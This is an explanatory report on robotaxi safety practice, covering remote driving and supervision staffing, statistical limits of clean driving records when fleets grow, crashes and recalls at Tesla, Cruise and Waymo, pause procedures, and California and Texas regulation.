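Remote driving needs a much better connection than remote assistance does. The camera image takes time to reach the driver's screen, and the driver's command takes time to reach the car. If the two delays total 0.3 seconds, a car at 30 mph travels 4 metres in that time, on top of the 20 metres it covers during a normal 1.5-second reaction. At 8 mph the delay adds only about 1 metre, which is one reason to restrict remote driving to slow manoeuvres, although even 1 metre is too much beside a parked car.

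An unpredictable delay is worse than a steady one. A driver can get used to steering slightly early, but not if the delay keeps jumping between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds.

A remote driver also sees less than someone in the car. Screens make distances harder to judge, and a low kerb may be out of the cameras' view. If a tyre touches the kerb, a person at the wheel would feel it and stop, but a remote driver may keep going.

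If the connection to remote assistance fails, the car has to detect the failure and stop by itself. This can be difficult because the system may have requested help when it could not interpret the scene, and it must still choose a safe place to stop there. A company can test this on a closed course by cutting the connection halfway through a manoeuvre. It should also map areas with weak signal and keep the cars out of them at first.

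### One person serving several cars

Remote support saves money only if each person serves more than one car. In *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) simulated a day of freeway traffic at 1,097 merge points in three California counties. In the simulation, a remote supervisor watched a merging car only when another vehicle could reach the same point at about the same time. This took over 99% fewer supervisors than putting one in every car.

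The saving is so large because the supervisors watched only during merges, and the study assumed that the cars could handle basic driving, such as keeping in lane. It estimates how many supervisors a company would need, not whether they could react in time over a real connection.

The researchers also used a formula for the share of requests that arrive when every supervisor is busy:

P = (aᵏ / k!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!)

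Here k is the number of supervisors, and a is the average number of requests that would be in progress if staff were unlimited. The value of a is the number of requests per hour times the average length of a request in hours.

Hickert and colleagues cite a rate of one remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles for Cruise's cars in San Francisco. At that rate, 100 cars each driving 100 miles a day would need help between 83 and 167 times an hour. If they make 120 requests an hour and each takes a minute, a is 2. The last column shows what happens if requests double.

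| Remote staff | Requests that find everyone busy | If requests double |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 62% |
| 4 | 9.5% | 31% |
| 6 | 1.2% | 12% |
| 8 | 0.09% | 3.0% |

Six people look sufficient on an ordinary day, but doubling the number of requests makes each one about ten times as likely to go unanswered. The real figures would probably be worse, because the formula treats an unanswered request as lost, whereas a stopped car would wait and hold up the requests behind it. The formula also assumes that requests are independent, but a power cut that darkens 20 sets of traffic lights would make many cars request help at once.

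A company should have enough staff for the hour when its cars request the most help. It also needs a rule for what the cars do when nobody answers. It should not make up for a staff shortage by rushing each request, because staff need time to understand an unfamiliar scene before they give advice.

### Crashes with a remote driver

Two of Tesla's crashes in Austin happened while a remote driver was in control. In July 2025, a robotaxi would not move forward and its safety monitor asked for help. A remote driver took over, accelerated, turned left, and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. Electrek reported a minor injury. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote driver hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

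In the July crash, the automated system had stopped making progress, and the stationary car was mainly a nuisance until a person trying to solve the problem caused a collision. The monitor in the car did not prevent either crash. Engadget reports that both monitors were behind the wheel, but in July 2025 Tesla's monitors normally sat in the passenger seat.

The public accounts don't establish whether delay, a poor view or a simple mistake was to blame. Each would need a different remedy, but a lower speed limit would give the remote driver more time in all three cases. Tesla could also keep the car's own collision avoidance active during remote driving, so that the car doesn't drive into an object it can detect.

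A third crash, in Houston, became public in July 2026. Its report was the first of 22 Tesla crash reports to list the driver as remote, according to ArenaEV's *The illusion of driverless Teslas revealed by latest NHTSA report*. The reports on the two Austin crashes had mentioned the remote drivers only in their written narratives.

Three crashes show that remote driving can cause harm, but not how often it does. Remote drivers take over when the system is already in difficulty, so comparing their crashes per mile with ordinary driving would be unfair. The useful figure is crashes per takeover. Three crashes in 3,000 takeovers would be a serious problem, and a much bigger one than three in 300,000. Electrek (2026) points out that Tesla doesn't disclose how often its remote operators intervene, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate.

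## Expanding the service and moving back a stage

A company that has taken the safety operator out of a few cars will want to run more cars in more places. Expansion reveals faults that didn't show up in the earlier stages because they were too small, so the company also needs a plan for moving back a stage.

### Why growth reveals new faults

Suppose a fault causes an incident once per million miles on average. The chance that it causes none during a 100,000-mile pilot is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. A fleet driving a million miles a week would have such an incident about once a week.

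| How often the fault causes an incident | Chance that a 100,000-mile pilot misses it | Average wait in a fleet driving a million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| Once per 100,000 miles | 37% | 17 hours |
| Once per million miles | 90% | 1 week |
| Once per 10 million miles | 99% | 10 weeks |
| Once per 100 million miles | 99.9% | Nearly 2 years |

A system can have many faults like this. If it has 20, each causing an incident once per million miles, the pilot would reveal about two of them and the fleet would reveal nearly all 20 within a month. Engineers would see a run of new problems even though the driving had not got worse.

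Expansion also changes the kind of driving. A pilot that runs in July tells the company almost nothing about school buses.

### How far a clean record reaches

A company can turn a record free of some event, such as a crash with an injury, into a forecast. Let r be the number of events per mile, and suppose that before the first mile every value of r is equally likely, which statisticians call a flat prior. After n event-free miles, Bayes' theorem gives r the probability density n·e^(−rn). The chance of no event in the next m miles is e^(−rm), averaged over that density:

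∫₀^∞ n·e^(−rn)·e^(−rm) dr = n/(n + m)

After one million event-free miles, the chance of no event is 91% over the next 100,000 miles, 50% over the next million and 9% over the next ten million.

Smaller steps don't improve these odds. Suppose a company has driven 100,000 event-free miles and takes each step only if it has a 90% chance of completing it without an event. Each step can then add a ninth of the miles driven so far, so the company needs 22 steps to reach a million miles. Its chance of reaching a million without an event is about 10%, the same as if it had taken one large step. Small steps help because the fleet is still small when the event happens, so fewer cars can repeat it while engineers look for the cause.

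The flat prior is pessimistic for a well-tested system, because it treats a crash every few miles as no less likely than a crash every few million miles. A company with good evidence from simulation and supervised driving can reasonably justify a more favorable prior.

### Building confidence from past safe operation

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes a way to use that evidence without overstating it. The assessor supplies one number, p, the probability before launch that the self-driving function has no fault that could cause a mishap. The method then assumes the worst case for everything else, which is a fault that causes mishaps too rarely to have shown up so far but often enough to cause one soon.

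Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have completed the past miles without a mishap, and let k be the future miles divided by the past miles. The chance of no mishap in the future miles is then at least the lowest value, over all x, of:

[p + (1 − p)·x^(1+k)] / [p + (1 − p)·x]

If p is 90% and the company wants to drive five times as far as it has so far, the lowest value is 94%, when x is about 0.69. The table shows how high p must be for 95% confidence.

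| Future miles, as a multiple of past miles | Confidence needed before launch |
|---|---|
| 5 | 92% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.04 | 7% |

A company's confidence that its robotaxis will drive safely over a distance much longer than they have already driven has to come almost entirely from what it believed before launch. The miles already driven without incident provide more of the evidence when the distance is shorter.

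Bishop and colleagues call the distance that a company can justify driving its confidence horizon. A growing fleet uses up that distance faster. With a constant fleet and k of 5, one clean year supports another five. If the company adds cars at a steady rate, total mileage rises with the square of time, so one clean year supports only about 1.45 more years (√(5 + 1) − 1). After five years of steady growth, the horizon would be about 7.2 years, and doubling the rate at which cars are added from then on would cut it to 5.8.

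An operator can therefore use the method to decide how fast to add vehicles. In one example, five vehicles run for two years and the operator then adds ten a month, which cuts the horizon to about ten months. If the operator adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon stays above 15 months.

Robotaxis only partly meet the method's assumptions, which are that each trip has the same independent chance of a mishap and that future trips resemble past ones. Summer driving, for example, can't support a forecast for winter. The calculation covers only mishaps that the self-driving function causes, so it leaves out mechanical failures and other people's reckless driving. A single mishap also reduces the calculated confidence to zero. That is sensible in an early pilot but makes the method unsuitable for a large fleet, which will have some crashes even if it is acceptably safe.

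The weakest part is the number the assessor supplies. Bishop and colleagues think a simple vehicle in a mine or factory could plausibly have a real chance of zero faults, but not one that relies on machine learning in traffic. For that kind of vehicle, they instead use the assessor's confidence that accidents are rarer than some very low rate. An assessor might be 80% confident that a car has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and want a 90% chance of no mishap. Future driving can then be up to three times past driving. One car's month without a mishap justifies running three cars the next month and nine the month after. After those 13 car-months, the nine cars could run for another 4.3 months.

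The approximation works only for early testing, roughly the first 100 car-months. If the 80% was too optimistic, the public faces more risk than the company has admitted, and a few months without incidents are unlikely to reveal the error.

### New software, vehicles and cities

Like the zero-event rule, these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. A company that changes either can still use the miles it drove before the change if it can show that the change made nothing worse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reviews methods for doing this when the company has driven few miles since then.

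Different changes weaken different parts of the safety case. A software update leaves the evidence about brakes and steering mostly intact, but the company has to re-examine all its evidence about driving decisions. With a new vehicle, the company has to check the hardware again and test whether the software copes with different sensor positions. In a new city the car is the same, but it may not have encountered snow, trams or hand-painted detour signs before. The company should go through its safety case claim by claim and mark which claims the evidence still supports.

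Software updates are particularly risky because they can reach every car within days. If an update introduced a fault that caused one incident per 100,000 miles, a fleet driving two million miles a week would have about 20 incidents in the first week. Sending the update to 5% of the cars first would reduce that to about one.

### Cruise

Cruise grew from five permitted cars in San Francisco in early 2022 to about 100 by day and 300 at night in August 2023, and was expanding to other cities. On 10 August, California's utilities commission let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, one of its cars collided with a fire engine responding to an emergency. The California DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed.

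On the night of 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact, and its software wrongly classified the collision as one. The car moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

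Here the car would have been safe staying where it first stopped, although pulling over often gets a car out of danger. A safety driver would almost certainly not have moved it.

A pilot of ordinary size would probably not have found this fault. In its recall filing for 950 cars, Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered only a few million miles by then, so either the collision happened unusually early or Cruise underestimated the risk.

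Cruise's account of the crash damaged the company more than the fault did. Cruise told the press that its car had braked after the other driver hit the pedestrian, but did not mention that the car then dragged the pedestrian, which many employees already knew. In meetings with regulators the next day, its staff relied on the video and did not explain what happened after the car first stopped. Cruise and the DMV later disagreed about how much of the video the department had seen. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full recording on 13 October.

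On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Its reasons included the risk to the public and misrepresentation by the company. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later and its supervised ones in November. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, resigned that month. In December the company dismissed nine senior staff and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

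Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that employees had intended to deceive them. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

Cruise moved back a stage in 2024, when its employees drove the cars manually in Phoenix, then supervised the automated system there and in Dallas and Houston. It never again carried passengers in driverless cars. That December General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis because of the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market. A safety driver could have contained the technical fault, but returning safety drivers to the cars could not restore regulators' trust or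 fund the extra years of work.

### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to wait while a school bus is stopped for children with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, were wrongly classified as blocking it, and drove on while children might still have been crossing.

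Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October after a media report. On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee ordered an urgent fix, which the company installed in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December.

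Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites NHTSA's figure that the fleet drives 2 million miles a week. At that pace, 12 citations in 50 days is about one per 1.2 million miles, so a 100,000-mile pilot of the new release would have had a 92% chance of producing no citations.

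Citations also undercount illegal passes of school buses, because somebody has to record the car. Austin's school district had cameras on its buses and counted 19 by early December. It asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo's chief safety officer told the station that the new software performed better than human drivers around school buses.

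The district's count reached 23 by late January. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the violations continued after the recall and the district repeated its request.

One of the later cases involved a different weakness, an error by a person brought in to make the service safer. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was loading children. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), six vehicles passed the bus. The other five were ordinary passenger vehicles, so human drivers clearly break this law too.

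In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix. Waymo said it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses run.

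None of this cancels Waymo's low overall crash rate.

### Tesla's driverless record

Tesla has run some cars without safety monitors since January 2026, but a car that crashed after that date may still have had a monitor aboard. In early April, for example, a robotaxi with a monitor aboard was at a stop sign when a pickup truck hit it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxi Rear-Ended While Stopped at Stop Sign, NHTSA Filing Shows*. The table groups some of the 2026 crashes by who was in the car. EVwire describes the Model Y crashes, and AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* describes the others.

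| Car and supervision | Crashes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless Model Y, June | 2 | Other vehicles hit stationary robotaxis in Austin and Dallas |
| Driverless Cybercab, September | 3 | Other vehicles hit two; the third drove over a concrete edge, across a pavement and off a kerb with a passenger aboard |
| Cybercab with a safety monitor, August | 1 | The car drove into a water-filled pothole at 5 mph |
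| Cybercab with a test driver, September | 4 | Crashes in Philadelphia, Austin, Tampa and Lehi, Utah, with minor injuries in two |

The test-driver crashes happened in the development programme and are weak evidence about the driverless service, because the cars had steering wheels and drove on highways that the driverless Cybercabs avoid. It is fair to exclude these crashes from the driverless record, but any assessment of a future highway service should include them.

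The federal robotaxi file held 43 Tesla reports by the autumn, up from 22 in July. Over roughly the same months, Tesla's driverless total rose from 380,000 miles to 3.1 million. If all 21 new reports involved driverless cars, the rate would be about one reported contact per 130,000 miles. The driverless rate may be lower because some of those cars had monitors. However, the dates don't match exactly, and late reports could raise the count.

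Most of the contacts were slight. The median speed before the crash across all 43 reports was 1 mph, and none of the crashes happened on a highway, so the reports are decent evidence about car parks and slow streets.

Tesla reports no injuries in its 3.1 million driverless miles. Assuming a flat prior on the injury rate, there is a 50% chance of no injuries in the next 3.1 million miles. At the average pace between July and October, about 30,000 miles a day, the fleet would cover that distance in about 100 days, or sooner if it kept growing.

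Tesla also changed vehicles as it expanded the service. It had 45 Cybercabs registered in Texas at the September launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026), and 449 by 21 October. Much of the driverless mileage came from the Model Y, so that mileage is better evidence for the Cybercab's driving software than for its doors, brakes or sensor layout.

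Crash reports don't capture traffic violations that don't lead to a crash. On 23 September NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones, and it opened a file on the petition on 9 October. Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026) reports that the evidence consists of three videos from social media and four incidents in the agency's database, with no crashes or injuries. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition, and it will open a formal investigation only if it grants the petition.

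Seven pieces of evidence can't show how often the cars speed. Tesla could find out from its logs by comparing each car's speed with the limit in force at the time. It could lower the cars' maximum speed near schools while it checks.

### A procedure for pausing

Waymo's freeway pauses in spring 2026 show what can go wrong when a company resumes a service it has paused. On 11 and 19 April its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its awareness of closures and its response to them. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

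The committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that software updates began on 16 June and freeway driving on 25 June. In November more cars entered a closed construction zone, and California barred Waymo from the state's freeways.

The April remedy dealt mainly with closures that Waymo could learn about in advance, and did not make the cars reliably recognise cones without advance notice. A company is less likely to accept a partial remedy if it has already written down what a full remedy must do.

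**Fix the triggers before each expansion.** The following are a reasonable starting set.

| Trigger | First response | Evidence needed to resume |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless car may have contributed to a serious injury | Stop driverless driving with that software | The cause, established from full recordings, and a fix that an independent reviewer accepts |
| Two cars make the same dangerous mistake | Remove the road type, manoeuvre or hours involved | Success in replays of every known case and in harder variations |
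| Minor incidents exceed a preset number | Stop adding cars; consider restoring the previous software | An explanation for the rise, and a return to the earlier rate |
| Remote staff can't answer requests in time | Run fewer cars | A successful drill at peak demand |

The preset number of incidents that moves a service back a stage should allow for chance. If a fleet averages two kerb strikes a week, it will have six or more in about 1.7% of weeks even if nothing has changed. A trigger of six would therefore produce about one false alarm a year, and a trigger of five would produce nearly three.

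**One person should be able to stop the cars.** The manager on duty should have the authority to impose the first response without asking anyone, and should face no penalty for a false alarm. A safety committee can then review the decision within a day. Resuming should require approval from a more senior body, with at least one member who has no responsibility for growth or launch dates. Waymo decided to issue a fix 38 days after its first known school-bus case. At 2 million miles a week, its cars drove about 11 million miles in that time.

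To move back a stage, the company can bring back safety drivers, shrink the operating domain, cut the fleet or reinstall earlier software. It should choose the step that deals with the fault. Avoiding school-run hours would have kept Waymo's cars away from most stopped school buses, but would have removed about eight hours of service each school day. Going back to the software from before 20 August would also have removed the new behaviour, but it could have brought back faults that the release had corrected.

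An operator can restrict its service before it has a permanent fix for a problem. When Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers were still working on the remedy, according to NHTSA.

A company that has let its safety drivers go can't put hundreds back in the cars overnight, so it should keep enough trained people to supervise a small fleet. Tesla would also have to park its standard Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, or use other vehicles.

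Engineers should test the whole remedy, which for the school-bus fault means the software, the question it sends to remote staff and their answer. They should first reproduce the failure in simulation with the old software, because otherwise the simulation can't show that the new version has fixed it. They can then vary the number of lanes, the lighting and the position of the bus, and repeat the hardest cases on a closed course with a real bus.

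Ordinary driving is a slow way to test for a rare fault. If the old software produced one citation per 1.2 million miles, the zero-event rule would require about 3.5 million miles without a citation to show that the new software's rate was lower. Counting encounters with stopped buses is quicker, and safety drivers can seek them out.

The company should return only a few cars to service at first and specify how many encounters will pass before the committee reviews the decision. If the fault recurs before then, the restriction should return automatically.

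Before making a public statement, the company should give regulators the full recording and a description in words of everything the car did, including after the first impact. The description should come from someone who has watched the recording to the end. If the description turns out to be wrong, the company should correct it the same day.

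## Meeting the rules in the United States

No federal agency licenses robotaxi services in the United States. The cars must meet federal equipment standards, but many states set their own conditions for driving without anyone at the wheel, and some require a separate licence to carry paying passengers. In those states, a company may be allowed to remove the safety operator but not to charge fares.

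| Authority | What it controls | How it usually acts |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Vehicle equipment, safety defects and crash reporting | Investigations and recalls, after the cars are on the road |
| State motor vehicle department | Whether and where automated cars may drive | Permits or authorisations |
| State passenger-service regulator, in some states | Fares and passenger protection | Operating licences |
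| City or airport | Airport pick-ups, emergency scenes and some kerb space | Local consent, or requests to the state |

Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. Most other countries require clearance before launch, as International Business Times' *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi* points out. The American standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. A car with all the usual human controls needs no NHTSA approval to drive itself, regardless of how well it drives, according to Infobae's *Robotaxi de Tesla bajo la lupa* (2026).

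Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones shows how federal and state powers differ. In June 2026 the company filed a federal recall and corrected its software, but the recall did not affect its state permits. In November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV's authority ends at the state line (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), so Waymo's suspension of freeway rides elsewhere was its own decision.

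NHTSA can also pressure companies without issuing a formal order. In July 2026 it wrote to the major developers about driverless cars that had blocked ambulances or driven into emergency scenes. News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026) reports that the agency planned to meet the companies by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

### California's road permits

California adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026. A company needs one permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to deploy, which means operating outside a testing programme.

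California requires ordinary-sized cars to complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Low-speed vehicles need 10,000 miles per phase, and heavy trucks need 500,000. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish a 50,000-mile phase in 50 days.

California is the only state that sets a minimum test mileage, according to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*. By the zero-event rule, the required 50,000 miles are enough to reveal a very bad system but provide almost no evidence about serious crashes. The requirement makes more sense as a minimum amount of experience than as a test of safety.

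Applicants must supply the rest of the evidence in the safety case. It must cover at least 14 areas that the DMV has specified, according to the law firm Covington, and the department can ask outside experts to help evaluate it. Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must give public notice and be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk," a phrase the rules do not define. Two companies with similar evidence could therefore get different decisions, and an applicant can't know in advance what crash rate would be low enough.

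A company must also apply to modify its permit before making any of seven kinds of change, including a change to its days of operation, and each modification brings further mileage and safety-case requirements. A company that plans to start on weekdays and add weekends later therefore has a reason to request permission for every day from the start. It would still expand in stages, but the DMV would have less control over them.

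Under the new rules, the DMV can respond to a problem by restricting a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions without closing the whole service. For example, it added a freeway ban to Waymo's deployment permit after the construction-zone incidents and after one car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

The California DMV's ban on Waymo robotaxis using freeways will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV has said the cars must be able to detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, among other things. It has not published a pass mark, such as a number of closures the cars must handle without an error.

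Several other rules affect how a company staffs its service:

- Staff must respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars out.
- Remote drivers and remote assistants must both meet qualification and training standards. Drivers also need a permit, while assistants need a valid driving licence but no permit.
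- Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company normally has 72 hours to report it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer requests priority because the driving seemed dangerous.

The new rules also require reports of system failures, hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled. These reports should be more useful than disengagement counts because they describe events that other road users would notice.

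### Permission to carry passengers

A DMV permit lets a company drive on California's roads, but it needs the California Public Utilities Commission's permission to carry passengers. It first applies for a charter-party carrier permit, the kind that limousine companies hold, and then joins one of four programmes for automated vehicles. ("Drivered" is the commission's word for a car with a safety driver.)

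| Programme | Safety driver aboard | May charge fares |
|---|---|---|
| Drivered Pilot | Yes | No |
| Driverless Pilot | No | No |
| Drivered Deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Driverless Deployment | No | Yes |

New entrants must attest to 30 days of on-road experience in California. A company applying to the Driverless Deployment programme also submits a passenger safety plan, and the commissioners vote on its application. If the DMV suspends a company's road permit, its permission to carry passengers lapses automatically, which is why Cruise lost both the permit and the permission in October 2023.

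The whole sequence can take years. Waymo logged more than 13 million test miles and obtained seven approvals between 2014 and 2023, when it gained permission to charge for driverless rides, according to Newsmax's *Tesla Yet to Advance California Robotaxi Permits* (2026).

Expansion also needs approval. CPUC (2026) records that Waymo filed a request on 28 January 2026, supplemented it in May and received approval on 14 August, 198 days after filing. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026) reports that the approval lets the company expand across 18 counties, although Waymo said it would do so gradually. The permitted area can therefore be much larger than the area where passengers can get a ride.

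The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) is still revising its rules. It opened the current proceeding in August 2025, and the scope includes driver-assistance systems (CPUC, 2025). On 3 December 2026 it voted 5–0 to adopt the first substantial set of changes, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026).

One change lets companies in the Driverless Pilot programme serve airports that consent. Under the adopted decision, a company emails the commission to confirm that it has the airport's permission. The September draft of CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) would have required these companies to update their passenger safety plans and wait for written approval from commission staff.

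The commission also required companies in two more programmes to disclose their operating domains. The draft specified a map, hours, road types, weather conditions and speeds. Tesla had objected that this information included trade secrets. The disclosures will help people understand where a service can run, but companies can omit details such as banned left turns.

The September draft left one question, whether children may ride alone, for a later decision.

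### Tesla's service in the Bay Area

Tesla has avoided most of this sequence by keeping a human driver in every car. Its Bay Area service uses a driver-assistance system that the state treats as Level 2, while California's rules for autonomous vehicles begin at Level 3. The state considers the operation a chauffeur service. Pat Tsen, a senior official at the commission, said the person at the wheel is legally the driver and not a safety monitor, according to The News Wheel's *Tesla Is Not Running a Robotaxi Service in California, State Regulator Confirms*.

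This classification let Tesla start charging fares without a safety case or a minimum test mileage. It also exempts the company from submitting the trip data required of Waymo and Zoox, including stoppages and remote interventions. The classification gave Tesla an advantage at airports as well. To serve San Jose airport, it needed only the airport's permission, which it obtained in October 2025, more than a year before the commission opened airports to the Driverless Pilot programme.

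However, the service brings Tesla no closer to removing the driver. Newsmax reports that in 2025 the company recorded no autonomous test miles in California for the sixth year in a row, leaving its total since 2016 at 562. In February 2026 it held only the permit for testing with a safety driver and had not applied for any other. In December it still lacked the permissions to run a driverless service.

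Musk has often blamed California's slow approval process. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised the California DMV, disagrees, saying of Tesla that "regulators are ready, and they are not." The record supports Smith on timing, because Tesla hasn't applied and so can't be waiting for a decision. If Tesla had registered ten of its Bay Area cars as autonomous test vehicles, they could have completed the supervised mileage in under two months.

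Tesla has reasonably questioned the rule that companies must test on California's roads and complete a fixed number of miles there. Its driverless cars had covered 3.1 million miles by October, mainly in Texas, and those miles are surely relevant to how the cars would drive in San Jose. They would be good evidence for a safety case, but Tesla would have to let the DMV examine it.

The wider dispute is over whether driver-assistance services should have their own rules. Tesla told the commission that Level 2 cars should be allowed in passenger service, as did Lyft and San Francisco's airport. Tesla also opposed extending the data reports to those cars, calling the reports burdensome. Letting the cars carry passengers seems reasonable, since ride-hailing drivers can already use similar systems. The case against reporting is weaker when a company markets the service as a robotaxi and passengers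 may think they are judging a self-driving system.

### What cities can do

California's cities cannot approve or reject robotaxi services in their own areas. The state's Public Utilities Commission refused to give them that power in 2020 because it feared conflicting local rules, according to Streetsblog California. The concern is reasonable, since a trip from San Francisco to San Jose passes through more than a dozen cities.

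The drawback became clear on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people attended San Francisco's fireworks. Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic and trapped shuttle buses taking people home. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, could not order the company to change its plans for the next large event. Instead, he wrote to the state's transport secretary and asked for four tests before large-scale deployment. Companies would have to show that they can clear disabled cars quickly, reroute during emergencies, share live data with local agencies and cope with surges in traffic.

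Other local officials want more authority. Murga (2026), in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, reports renewed calls for it in San Diego after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station. The April rules do let cities close an area to driverless cars during an emergency and let airports refuse them.

New York has been more restrictive than California and requires a licensed person in the car during testing. In August 2025 New York City allowed Waymo to test up to eight cars in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn, with a specialist behind the wheel. Early the next year Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited driverless services outside the city, but she withdrew the plan in February. A rule like New York's keeps the protection of a safety driver, whose attention can lapse, and prevents companies from gathering evidence on how their cars perform without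 a driver on local streets.

### Texas

For years, Texas had no permit for driverless cars, and state law barred cities from regulating them. In June 2025 Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 2807, which requires a company to get authorisation from the Texas DMV before operating commercially without a human driver.

The law took effect on 1 September 2025, but authorisation did not become mandatory until late May 2026, after the department had written its rules. Tesla therefore didn't need the department's authorisation when it removed its first safety monitors in Austin in January 2026.

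To obtain it, a company must state that its vehicles:

- can obey traffic law
- have a device that records their operation
- meet federal safety standards or hold an exemption
- can come to a safe stop if the driving system fails
- are registered, titled and insured

The company must also give the state a plan with instructions for emergency crews on how to deal with the cars. Officials check that the company has supplied the required statements and plan, but they don't test the cars or require a safety case. If the cars endanger the public, the department can suspend, revoke or restrict the company's authorisation.

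| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV permit | No driverless authorisation needed |
| Removing the safety driver | Separate permit after 50,000 test miles | Authorisation based on the company's statements |
| Commercial deployment | Another permit after 50,000 driverless miles | Same authorisation |
| Charging fares | Separate robotaxi programme | No separate robotaxi programme |
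| Safety evidence | Safety case, reviewed by the DMV | Company certifies that it meets the conditions |
| After a problem | Limits on fleet, place, speed or weather; suspension | Restriction, suspension or revocation |
| City powers | Emergency closures, but no veto | State law bars local regulation of driverless cars |

The best argument for California's approach is that regulators can catch a bad system before it hurts anyone. Autoware, the open-source system that crashed about once every 332 miles in the University of Michigan's simulations, should not pass a competent review. In Texas, a company that trusted such a system could sign the required statements, and officials might learn of the mistake from a crash.

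The best argument for Texas's approach is that delay can also hurt people. Suppose the state holds up a fleet of 1,000 cars for six months, each of which would have driven 100 miles a day in place of a human driver. At the rates Waymo reports for itself and for human drivers, the delay would lead to about 56 extra injury crashes. But if the cars had injury crashes at twice the human rate, the same delay would prevent about 68.

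A regulator can't know in advance which of these is closer to the truth, so a review is only as useful as its ability to separate good systems from bad ones. California's safety case could help do that, but its mileage minimum mostly can't. A review is also more useful before a company's first driverless rides than before it enters its twentieth city, because by then the regulator can examine its driverless record.

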